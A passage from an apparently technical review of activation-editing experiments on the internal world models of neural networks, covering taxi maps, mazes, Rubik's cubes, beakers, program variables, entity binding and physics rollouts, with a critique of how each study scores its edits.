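The prompt has four positions: an origin, a destination, a slot for the current location, and the move. The researchers replaced the activations at the first three positions with averages over many rides to remove information about any particular route. They then added the chosen intersection's direction at the third position, in layers 1 to 18. At the fourth position, which they didn't edit, they measured how much the reading for each of 4,516 intersections grew as they strengthened the edit.

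The correct next intersection had the largest increase in a reading taken inside the model for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and one of the five largest for 93.3%. A random guess would be right about once in 4,516 tries. Because the score depends on this internal reading, it measures whether the edit carries through to the next state, but not whether the model then chooses a suitable move.

Neighbouring intersections tend to have similar directions, so the correct reading could grow partly because the model carries the old location forward. But the move must matter too, because in a smaller model, a control with a different move had lower top-five accuracy at every stage of training that the researchers measured.

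A poor result on this test is hard to interpret. Between 30,000 and 300,000 training steps, the smaller model's top-five accuracy fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, even though linear probes that predict the next intersection from the activations improved from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the model came to rely more on several past locations, while the test supplies only one. They treat success as good evidence that a model represents the streets, but don't treat failure as evidence that it doesn't.

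The researchers prefer the probes for comparing models. In the large random-walk model, the probes found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for starting intersections left out of the probes' training. But the directions that represent intersections also encode latitude and longitude almost linearly, so a linear probe for "N" might find the next intersection partly by shifting the location northward, without using a stored street.

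### Why a wrong location can pass a legality test

There are more intersection directions (4,516) than dimensions in the residual stream, so the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Just 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variance. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91.4% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, where an affordance is a move that a place allows.

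Affordance packing can hide a failed edit from a legality test. Suppose an edit should move the taxi to a corner where only north and east are legal, but the model instead represents a corner a mile away that has the same two legal moves. The model could still put all its probability on north and east and get a perfect legality score. The mistake would show up only later in the ride, or immediately if the two corners called for different choices between north and east.

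The model makes similar mistakes without any edit. On long rides, the wrong intersection sometimes has the strongest reading. When the model recovered, the directions for the wrong and correct intersections had a median cosine similarity of 0.65, and the two intersections usually had the same legal moves. In one group of mistakes that led to illegal moves, the median similarity was 0.38, and the intersections typically shared only a third of their legal moves.

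Beckmann and colleagues also caused such mistakes deliberately. They added the direction of a wrong intersection to 400 states in which the model had located the taxi correctly. The model's top move became illegal at the true location in 18% to 48% of cases, depending on the strength of the edit. All of these moves were legal at the wrong intersection. In the remaining cases, the top move was legal at the true location, but the edit may still have worked, because the same move may have been legal at both places.

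### A correct map and a lost taxi

These results suggest another explanation for the incoherent map that Vafa and colleagues found. The rides used to reconstruct the map connect places a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in rides like those used for training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides.

Beckmann and colleagues generated more rides of this kind and found that 57.4% of the illegal moves came at least 60 moves into the ride with at least 20 still to go. Only 5.4% of the states in these rides, and 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, met both conditions. In such states the model's signal for the true location weakens, and overlapping signals for other intersections can then promote illegal moves.

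If the model has a good map but loses track of its location, correcting the location should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. A model with a mostly wrong map probably wouldn't improve this much, because it would often have the wrong legal moves even for the correct location.

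The compression score is still well below 1, so a weak location signal may not be the only cause. In addition, random errors produced a more accurate map at the same error rate. This may be because a model that has lost its place can make several moves that fit another part of the city, while the random errors were independent of one another.

The teleportation test could not have revealed this weakness because it edits the location after a single move, long before most of the illegal moves occur. Its high success rate is evidence that the model can use a location when the signal is strong, but not that it can keep track of one over a long ride.

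### Adding and removing connections in a maze

Unlike the taxi models, which learn one map during training, the models trained in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) receive a new map in every prompt. The prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each one, and then gives the start and target cells. The model writes the path between them. The mazes have no loops, so each has only one solution.

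Spies and colleagues studied two six-layer models, Stan and Terry. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the prompt, while Terry used rotary embeddings, which encode the relative positions of tokens. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy information about a connection's two cells to the semicolon that follows. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this layer's output and used decision trees to find the features that indicate each connection. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan combined a connection-specific feature with one common to all connections.

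The researchers added a connection by raising its feature to the highest value observed in a small sample, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They applied each edit at every semicolon and tested 200 examples per connection. An edit succeeded if the model's path fitted the altered maze.

Adding a connection can open a shortcut and change the correct path. Removing a connection from a maze without loops splits the maze in two and may leave no path to the target. The removal tests therefore start with an extra connection in the prompt, which the edit then removes.

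Adding connections worked better than removing them, but the comparison is fair only for Terry. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases, while every removal failed because the prompts contained more connections than Stan could handle. Stan would have failed on those prompts even without the edit.

Edits successfully added connections in Stan, even though it failed on the same mazes when the extra connection was in the prompt. The longer prompt used positions that Stan never encountered in training, while the edit left the prompt's length unchanged. Activations copied from the longer prompt would therefore have been a poor reference.

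Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But removals may be harder simply because the edit changes only the semicolons and leaves the two cells of the removed connection in the prompt, where later layers might read them again. The prompt has no entry that conflicts with an added connection, because it doesn't list closed connections.

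Edit strength mattered here too. Setting an added connection's feature to a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well than setting it to its observed maximum.

Sparse autoencoder features were much more useful for these edits than they were in the chess study by Davis and colleagues. In the maze models, individual features matched connections closely, and replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction didn't change the models' behaviour. Earlier attempts to edit maze models with linear probes had failed. Spies and colleagues think editing along a single probe direction also disturbed the feature common to all connections in models like Stan.

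### Replacing the state of a Rubik's cube

Every move is legal in every state of a Rubik's cube, so a legality score would be perfect whether or not an edit worked. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether the model's next move brought the edited cube closer to being solved.

The smaller puzzle is a 2 × 2 × 2 cube with 24 coloured squares. It has about 3.67 million states, none more than 11 moves from the solution. The model receives the colours of a scrambled cube and learns to write a shortest solution. The data don't include the colours after each move, so the model has to work them out if it uses them.

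Gupta and colleagues compared three training regimes. Standard fine-tuning trains the model only to predict solution moves. State pretraining first trains the model to predict all the cube's colours after random moves, then trains it on solutions. Joint training combines the two tasks. Only the first regime tests whether a representation of the cube's state emerges from predicting moves alone, because the other two explicitly train the model to predict that state.

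For each edit, the researchers chose a true state S and a target state T at the same distance from the solution. A good move takes the cube one step closer to the solution. They required S and T to have no good moves in common, and counted an edit as successful if the model's top move was good for T. They took the correct answers for the small cube from a table of every state and used a solver to calculate them for the standard 3 × 3 × 3 cube.

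The edit replaces the colours of all the squares at once:

h ← (I − Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ/‖vᵢ‖²)h + Σᵢ αᵢṽᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the probe direction for square i's old colour, and ṽᵢ is the direction for its new one. The first term removes the old colours and the second adds the new ones. The removal is exact only if the old directions are perpendicular. If two were identical, for example, the formula would subtract the same component twice and reverse its sign. The researchers then rescaled the vector to its original length and repeated the edit at layers 5 to 7 of the eight-layer model.

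They increased each strength αᵢ until the probe read the new colour with a fixed margin over the alternatives. This sets the strength in each case without using the correct move, but they chose the margin by comparing success rates across the three regimes.

Across 36,440 test cases on the small cube, edits succeeded more often in models with state pretraining or joint training than in those with standard fine-tuning. State pretraining and joint training also led to larger increases in the total probability of good moves for T. This measure is useful because an imperfect model may choose a good move for T by accident before the edit. The overall pattern was the same on the larger cube.

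Gupta and colleagues conclude that explicit training on the cube's state makes a model rely on that state more. The result could also reflect probe quality, because each edit uses directions from the model's own probes. If those directions are inaccurate, the edit may fail to write T even if the model relies heavily on the cube's state. In a separate experiment on the small cube, average probe accuracy was 39% without state pretraining and 75% after five passes through a small set of pretraining data.

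The models also differ in how well they solve cubes. On the larger cube, the model given standard fine-tuning on all the data solved 15.0% of test cases within three moves of the shortest length, compared with 24.2% for the model with state pretraining and 26.8% for the jointly trained model. A weak solver may choose a bad move even when the edit has written T correctly. To account for this, one could give each model T as an ordinary scrambled cube, measure how often it finds a good move without an edit, and compare the edited model's success rate with that figure.

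## Changing entities and program variables in language models

A text can describe a world just as a list of moves describes a board. If somebody puts a key in a chest in one sentence and takes it out in the next, nobody can take it out of the chest in the third. A symbolic simulator stores facts such as the key's location, updates them after every sentence and checks which continuations are consistent with them. For program code, the simulator is an interpreter, which runs the program.

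Unlike the taxi and chess models, a language model gets a new world in every prompt, and its answer often covers very little of that world. An answer about one box gives no information about the others, whereas a single Othello prediction covers all sixty squares.

### How a simulator judges a sentence

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, write the world state as a list of propositions, such as "the chest contains the key". Text usually doesn't settle whether every proposition is true, so the simulator keeps every situation that fits the text so far. A proposition is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown.

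The experiments used two tasks, Alchemy and TextWorld. In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them, so the simulator can always compute what each beaker holds. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player explores rooms and handles objects, and many propositions stay unknown until the player reaches the right room.

As in chess, the simulator can determine which continuations fit the state, but not how probable each should be. The natural score is therefore the share of generated sentences that fit the target state. Like legal probability mass, this score doesn't measure whether the model assigns the right probability to each continuation that fits.

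### Emptying a second beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas edited two pretrained models, BART and T5, after training them further to write the next Alchemy instruction. In both models, an encoder turns the text into vectors and a decoder writes the instruction from those vectors. The decoder has no other access to the text.

Linear probes on the encoder's output gave the exact contents of 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5. Assuming no beaker had changed would have been right for 62.7%. The information about a beaker was mostly in the vectors for its initial description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", even when later instructions had changed its contents.

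For the edit, the researchers wrote two texts with the same initial descriptions. One ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They took the encoder's output for the first text and replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. That description had the same words in both texts, but its vectors differed because a different instruction followed it. In the target state, both beakers are empty.

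The decoder then generated instructions, and a program checked whether they involved an empty beaker:

| Encoder output | Model | Fits an empty first beaker | Fits an empty second beaker | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | BART | 96.2% | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Second text | BART | 24.1% | 87.7% | 16.1% |
| Edited | BART | 86.7% | 64.8% | 57.7% |
| First text | T5 | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
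| Second text | T5 | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Edited | T5 | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

The edit raised the share of instructions consistent with both beakers being empty by about 37 percentage points in each model. But it also lowered the share consistent with the first beaker being empty by 9.5 points in BART and 6.2 in T5, even though that beaker was empty before and after the edit.

As with the Rubik's cube models, it would be fairer to compare the edited model's score with the unedited model's score on the target state than with 100%. Here, that means running the unedited model on a text in which both beakers are drained.

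Emptying a beaker is also fairly easy to imitate. A model could pass by never mentioning the second beaker, just as a chess model could pass a deletion test by never moving the deleted piece. Changing a beaker's contents from one unit to three would be a harder test, because draining three units would become possible.

Li, Nye and Andreas probed the TextWorld models but did not edit them, and their probes suggest that editing these models would be harder. In T5, a probe could read a relation such as "the key is in the chest" about as well from the words for one of the two objects as from the words for both. Reading an object's state from the words for a different, randomly chosen object lowered accuracy by only one to three points. An edit to the words for the key might therefore leave the old fact readable in several other places. The target state also needs more detail than in Alchemy,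 since a key that is no longer in the chest has to be somewhere else.

### A three-line program and the time of an edit

Consider this program:

```
x = 3
y = x + 1
z = y * 2
```

An interpreter runs the lines in order and finishes with x = 3, y = 4 and z = 8. The table gives the final values when someone pauses the program, changes one variable and resumes the run.

| Edit | Time of the edit | Final x | Final y | Final z |
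|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| x becomes 5 | after line 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| x becomes 5 | after line 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| x becomes 5 | after line 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| y becomes 7 | after line 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| y becomes 7 | after line 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| y becomes 7 | after line 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Changing x after line 1 changes all three values. Changing x after line 2 does not change y or z, because line 2 stored the number 4 in y rather than a link to x. Changing y after line 1 has no effect on the result, since line 2 overwrites y. To define a complete target state, the researcher therefore has to specify which line runs next as well as "set x to 5".

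*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares an activation swap to a programmer pausing two runs of a program at a breakpoint (a marked line where the program pauses), copying a variable's value from one run to the other, and continuing. The variable in that study is the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a piece of code, not a variable in the code.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests almost the same program with an edit to written text. A function sets y to x + 1, returns y * 2, and is called with x = 3. The model writes out the variables line by line and answers 8. The researchers then change the written value of y from 4 to 7 and have the model answer again. The new answer should be 14. The timing of the edit is clear because the written record shows that y has been set but not yet multiplied.

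How a program is written also determines which variables the interpreter can edit. The single line z = (3 + 1) * 2 has no x or y, although a model may still compute the 4 internally. *Debugging code world models* (2026) splits nested expressions into separate assignments so the intermediate values appear in the program's trace. This corrected a limited share of the errors made by models that predict program execution.

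A transformer processes all the lines of a program together, layer by layer, so an activation edit is made at a text position and a layer rather than at a breakpoint between lines. Suppose the vector at "3" holds the value of x, and the positions in line 2 read it in layer 6. Changing the vector before layer 6 corresponds to an edit after line 1. Changing it after layer 6 corresponds to an edit after line 2, as long as no later layer reads x again.

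But the model may not compute y and z until the prompt asks for them. In that case, an edit to x would change y and z even at a late layer, just as changing one cell in a spreadsheet updates every formula that depends on it. A researcher who expected y to stay at 4 would see this as an error, although the edit worked correctly because the model had not yet computed y.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to test whether a small network that counts keeps a running count in its hidden state or counts the earlier tokens again at every step. The researchers copy the hidden state from one sequence into another and look at the outputs at later positions. Those outputs should change if the network keeps a running count in that state, but not if it recounts.

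### Changing what Karel's instructions mean

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) also compare a model with an interpreter, but they intervene on something else. The programs are written in Karel, a simple teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers.

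Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 random programs. Each program came after five pairs of grids, and each pair showed the world before and after the program ran. The training text never included the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs were correct.

While the model wrote a program, the researchers ran the same instructions in an interpreter. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes did well, but they could have learned to work out the robot's state from a list of instructions in the activations.

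To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In a more drastic version, "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and the other instructions also changed. They reran the same programs with the new meanings to get new robot states, then trained new probes to predict those states from the original activations.

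If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. They did worse:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | More drastic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 2-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on the three properties and are out of 100. Swapping left and right lowers them only slightly, probably because the robot's new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one, which a probe can easily compute. The largest probe's score drops the least, as expected if it does more of the computation itself.

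This intervention changes the interpreter and the probe but leaves the model's activations and output unchanged. The experiment is therefore evidence that the robot's state can be decoded, but not that it can be edited.

An edit to the running state would change which way the model represents the robot as facing partway through a program. The interpreter would then run the model's remaining instructions from the new direction and check whether they produced the required grid. Because every program has to work for all five pairs of grids, and the robot may face a different way in each, the target would have to specify five robot states at once.

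### Following a value from variable to variable

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) edited program variables inside a model. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. The first sixteen lines each set a letter equal to a digit or another letter, and the model must give the value of the letter on the last line. Finding the answer takes up to four steps, and the model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

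A shortened program might contain k = 2, j = k, w = j and b = j, after which the model has to give the value of w. To find where the model stored the value, the researchers changed the first digit in the chain, ran the changed program and copied its activations into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If the answer changed to the new digit, the copied vector must have carried that digit.

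In many programs, the digit moved along the chain over successive layers. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 carried it over the first step, and heads in layers 7 to 9 carried it over the next two. But when the digit was on the first line, the model often copied it straight to the end of the prompt in layer 1. Whether a variable has received its value by a given layer can therefore depend on the program.

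Wu and colleagues then found 10 directions that identified the digit and 26 that identified the variable name, and swapped only the activations along those directions. The model gave the expected answer in 92.17% of the digit swaps and 87.08% of the name swaps.

These tests check only the variable that the prompt asks about. In the example, changing k at the start should change k, j, w and b. Changing j after it has received its value from k should change j, w and b but leave k at 2. Both edits give the same answer for w, so asking about w can't show which edit took place.

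Checking the other letters would take little extra work. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the question at the end doesn't affect the activations of the earlier lines, so a researcher could make the same edit to those lines and then ask for k, j, w and b in turn.

Pretrained language models seem to work more like the spreadsheet. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) used chains such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, followed by a request to print D. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the influence of "apple" on the answer stayed at the word's original position until about layer 32, then moved to the end of the prompt. The length of the chain had almost no effect on the layer where this happened. Earlier layers had traced the chain of names back from D.

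Changing "apple" at its original position in layer 25 should therefore still change the answer for D, because the model has no separate copy of the word for D at that stage. If an interpreter changed K after running all three lines, D would still be "apple", so the edit can't correspond to a change made after the assignments.

Jin and colleagues also found that thirteen pretrained models could reliably follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. With longer programs, a wrong answer after an edit may reflect the model's usual errors rather than the edit. A small component they trained and added to a single layer raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%, so researchers could test a modified model on much longer programs.

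### Repairing a wrong answer

Activation edits can also correct a model that has lost track of its prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of entities, each with its own task, followed by some distracting words, and then asked for one entity's task. The target state is the one the prompt describes.

Whenever a probe's reading differed from the model's answer, the edit pushed the activations towards the probe's reading. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while random vectors of the same length corrected 21. With the true answer as the target instead of the probe's reading, the edit corrected 241.

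Earlier in training, after 8,000 steps, the same method corrected 56 of 298 wrong answers but lowered total accuracy on the 400 questions from 25.5% to 23.8%. These figures imply that about 63 of the 102 answers that had been right became wrong, compared with about 2 of 129 in the fully trained model. Counting only the corrected answers would miss this difference.

### Swapping and removing objects in boxes

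A prompt may state that box R contains a rabbit and box S contains a sock. To answer a question about what is in R, the model has to connect R with the rabbit. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with binding IDs, which are vectors that act as matching labels. The representations of R and the rabbit carry one label, and those of S and the sock carry another.

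By adding and subtracting vectors, researchers can change the labels that link entities to attributes in a language model. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small set of directions that mainly encode the order in which entity-attribute pairs appear. Editing along these directions made models connect an entity with a different attribute.

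*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies its edit at the question, subtracting the average vector for questions about the first pair and adding the average vector for questions about the second. The edit counts as a success if the model gives the other entity's attribute.

For a simulator, it matters where the label changes. Exchanging the labels of R and S in the description should put the sock in R and the rabbit in S, and leave the toy in T. This creates a new world state, which a researcher can check with three questions. Changing the label at the question has the same effect as asking about S instead of R. The contents of the boxes stay the same, and there is only one answer to check.

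Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how a model handles a prompt that tells it to swap the contents of two boxes. The model could update all the boxes at that point, or keep the original contents and apply the swap only when it answers a question.

They copied activations from a prompt with different contents at two places: the full stop after the swap instruction and the colon just before the answer. They then repeated the test with questions about all three boxes. Copying at the full stop had a clear effect only for box R, though it should have affected all three answers if the model had stored the new contents of every box there. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect for every box.

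Oh and Demberg conclude that the model applies the swap mainly when it retrieves the answer. The test at the full stop would miss an updated state spread over several positions, but other results also support this conclusion. For example, the object's name influenced the answer directly from its place in the original description, not through an updated entry for the box.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion using seven boxes and instructions to put, remove and move objects. At the last word of the prompt, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 30% for the location of every object mentioned in the prompt. The model seems to collect the facts about one box when asked about it, without keeping a complete list of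 where the objects are.

Tang and colleagues found that the model handles removal by marking the object as removed. To erase this mark, they deleted the probe's directions from the activations. They counted the edit as fully successful only if the model's answer included the removed object again and still included the box's other objects.

Erasing the mark at the object's name worked in the early layers. Erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object, although probes decoded the removal more accurately there. The mark the model uses therefore seems to apply to an object regardless of which box it is in.

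This predicts a mistake that a simulator can easily detect. If a hat is in box 3 and the text removes "the hat" from box 0, the hat should stay in box 3. CodeLlama-13B omitted it from box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

The edits were tested with a question about only one box. If two boxes each contain a pill and the text removes one pill, erasing the mark should restore that pill and leave the other box unchanged. A second question, about the other box, would show whether the edit changed it too.

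### Tracking a whole arrangement

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Every possible order of the objects has its own token, so one correct token means that every object is in the right place.

The researchers took activations from a run on one sequence and restored them in a run on another sequence with a different first rearrangement. They then measured how strongly the model predicted the final order of the sequence the activations came from. The results were consistent with a method that combines rearrangements in groups, and did not fit a model that updates the order one step at a time.

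With four rearrangements a, b, c and d, the model first combines a with b and c with d, and then combines the two results. At the third position, it separately computes the order after a, b and c because it has to predict that order too, but the fourth prediction does not use that order.

Suppose a researcher changes the completed order at the third position, where it is correct and readable. A simulator would apply d to the new order and get a different final result. A model that uses the grouping method would still give the old result, because its fourth position combines ab with cd.

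Some of the models also used a separate mechanism to track parity, which is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps. Restoring activations in these models' middle layers had a partial effect, giving final orders with the wrong parity.

### How much of the state each study checks

| Study | What changes | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Nye and Andreas | Whether a beaker is empty | Whether generated instructions fit both empty beakers |
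| Wu and colleagues | A digit or variable name | One answer token |
| Jin, Deng and Wang | The word or a link in a chain | One answer token |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | The answer to a question about one entity | One answer token |
| Oh and Demberg | The contents or labels of boxes | Usually one answer; all three boxes in one test |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether an object counts as removed or present | The object and the rest of one box |
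| Li, Guo and Andreas | Activations for the start of a sequence | The order of all objects, in one token |
| *Breaking the Chain* | A written variable value | The function's return value |

None of these studies edits a program variable in a model's activations and then checks the value of every variable against an interpreter's.

In the three-line program, an edit that sets x to 5 after line 1 should give x = 5, y = 6 and z = 12. A model may work out each answer separately, so it could answer 12 for z but still answer 4 for y. A test that asks only for z would count this as a complete success. For an edit after line 2, z should be 8 with or without the edit, so the researcher has to ask for x as well.

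## Whether an edit carries through later steps

Most of the tests so far end after one prediction, so they can't show whether a sequence model carries an edit forward through later steps. A simulator of a game or a physical scene does carry it forward, because it applies its rules to the edited state and then to each state that results, without using the earlier events. A program interpreter works the same way. If x is set to 5 while the program is paused, x stays 5 after it resumes until a later line changes it.

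Take the Othello position after Black's opening move D3, with an edit that turns D4 white. White then plays C5, which is legal with or without the edit and flips D5 to white. Black's legal moves now depend on what has happened to the edit:

| Board behind the prediction | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| D4 white, D5 flipped (correct) | C4, C6, D6, E6 |
| D4 black again, D5 flipped | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 |
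| D4 white, D5 not flipped | B5, C4, E6, F5 |

This test would measure three things separately that a single score would combine. White's predicted moves before C5 show whether the model used the edited state. Whether D5 flips shows if the model updated that state by the right rule. Whether D4 stays white shows if the edit persisted even though the move list still implies that D4 is black.

If White replies with D2, which is legal only on the edited board, the move list would become an illegal game, unlike anything in training. A wrong prediction after D2 might come from the illegal sequence rather than from a lost edit.

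None of the Othello or chess studies described above reports such a test. Karvonen samples five moves from each edited chess position, but these are alternatives for the same turn. Yuan and Søgaard have their models generate two consecutive Othello moves, but without an edit. The nearest case is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), edits to the network's internal state made it form and carry out a longer route than necessary. The effect lasted over several moves, but the edit changed the network's plan rather than its record of the board, so the rules of Sokoban don't determine what it should do next.

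### Why a transformer may lose the edit

For its next prediction, the Othello model receives the original move list plus one new move at the end. If a researcher edited the last vector after layer 5, the first five layers at the new position recompute the board from early-layer vectors that the edit didn't change. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the underlying constraint. Activations pass from shallow layers to deep ones, so a deep result can reach the shallow layers only if the model outputs it as a token and then receives that token as input.

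If the program running the model keeps the edited vector in memory, layers 6 to 8 can still read it when processing the new position. This probably makes little difference in Othello, where those layers hardly rely on earlier positions.

A recurrent model computes each hidden state from the one before it:

zₜ₊₁ = T(zₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where o is the new observation, if there is one. Earlier observations affect later predictions only through z. An edit to z therefore leaves no second record of the old world for the model to reread, although a new observation can still contradict the edit.

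### Moving a disc for one frame

Brodjian and colleagues measured how long an edit lasts in Rayworld, a simulated world in which two discs move at constant velocity. An eight-layer transformer receives each frame as a row of 128 brightness values and predicts the next row. The edit uses an inverse map to overwrite the last activation vector at one layer, moving one disc to a new place while keeping its velocity.

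In 32 test cases, the prediction at the edited frame had an Edit Index of +0.61 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.64. This index means that, on the pixels that should change, the prediction was about four times as close to the edited world as to the original one. One step later, the Edit Index was −0.63, so the ratio was roughly reversed.

By the second step, the input contains a series of frames with the disc on its old path, followed by one predicted frame with the disc in its new place. The next prediction mostly follows the older frames.

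The model therefore used the edit, but contrary evidence overrode it. The test provides much less evidence about whether the model can move the relocated disc by the right rule. Discs never jump in the training data, so training doesn't determine what should follow a history that contains a jump. Returning the disc to its old path may even be a sensible response to one frame that is inconsistent with all the others.

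The street test on the taxi model removed the earlier route, so it could not show whether a location written into the model's internal state would persist after a route that contradicted it.

### Rewriting the history

To fix this, Brodjian and colleagues change the earlier frames to agree with the edit. They first calculate where the edited disc would have been in those frames. If the edit puts it at x = 2.0 and it moves 0.1 to the right per frame, it must have been at 1.9 one frame earlier and 1.8 the frame before that. The other disc keeps its original path.

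They then rebuild the history from the beginning, keeping the first frame unchanged. At each later step, the model reads the frames rewritten so far, the inverse map overwrites the model's last activation vector with the calculated state, and the model's prediction becomes the next frame of the new history. The simulator supplies the states but does not render any frames. Once the history reaches the edited frame, the model continues without further edits.

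In the examples Brodjian and colleagues show, the disc stays on its new path through 15-step rollouts. They don't give a score for these rollouts, so it is unclear how often the method works or how accurate the later frames are.

The method needs an earlier state that leads to the edited one. This is easy to find in Rayworld, where motion is reversible, but not in Othello, because the board doesn't record which discs the last move flipped and no legal game reaches many of the recoloured boards. If a legal game does lead to the target board, the researcher could give the model that game instead. Even in Rayworld, a disc placed just inside a wall and moving away from it must have come through the wall.

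The rewritten frames also drift from what the simulator would render, and each one becomes input for the next, so errors may build up over a longer history.

The rollout tests something different from the single write. After the rewriting, the input describes the edited world, so the model no longer has to maintain a state that conflicts with its input. The rollout shows that the model can continue from the new history, and that a series of written states can produce such a history. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a recurrent model might not need the rewriting.

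### One velocity change and twelve unaided steps

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a recurrent model with a 192-dimensional hidden state. Its world contains two round objects that move around a square arena, bounce off the walls and collide. The model receives noisy positions and velocities as numbers, not images.

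The edit changes one velocity component of one object at step 7. To find directions for it, Liu and Chen took 1,024 pairs of hidden states, one from the original trajectory and one from a trajectory with the changed velocity. They subtracted one from the other and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the differences. A linear regression then predicts how far to move along each direction from the current physical state and the requested change. With four directions, the edit is

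z* = z + U₄c,

where the columns of U₄ are the directions and c holds the four predicted amounts. Liu and Chen apply it once, then let the model run for 12 steps with no observations and no further edits.

They compare the result with the simulator's trajectory from the edited state. The table gives the largest errors they allow. In the first four rows, each error is divided by a typical spread of the measured quantity. In the contact cases, the original trajectory includes a collision or a bounce.

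| What the score measures | Limit without contact | Limit with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the edited velocity at step 7 | 0.389 | 0.467 |
| Error in 13 derived quantities at step 7, such as the distance between objects | 0.653 | 0.657 |
| Error in all positions and velocities over the next 12 steps | 0.287 | 0.551 |
| Largest error among the seven values the edit should preserve | 0.339 | 0.256 |
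| Largest violation of the physical rules | 20.3 | 10.5 |

A case passes if it meets all five limits. A trained model passes if at least 80% of its cases pass both with and without contact, the median errors are within the limits, and the control edits give the required results. The method passes if at least two of three separately trained models pass.

Liu and Chen chose the number of directions on three models. One and two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed. They then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three new models, with 256 cases of each kind:

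| New model | Cases passed without contact | Cases passed with contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | fail |

For comparison, when the models received the edited velocity as an ordinary observation, at least 92.2% of cases passed in every group.

The controls test whether the effect is specific to the requested change. Random changes of the same size failed in all three new models. The controls with an edit to the wrong object, an edit at the wrong time, or no edit also gave the results the rules required. Directions fitted at step 7 still worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 under the same two-out-of-three rule.

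The contact cases are the best evidence that the model updates an edited state by the right rule. Changing a velocity before a collision alters where and how the objects meet, and the model has to compute those consequences itself. However, the limit on physical violations is loose, because it allows the objects to overlap by about 0.10 when their centres should never be closer than 0.50.

### How much the limits let through

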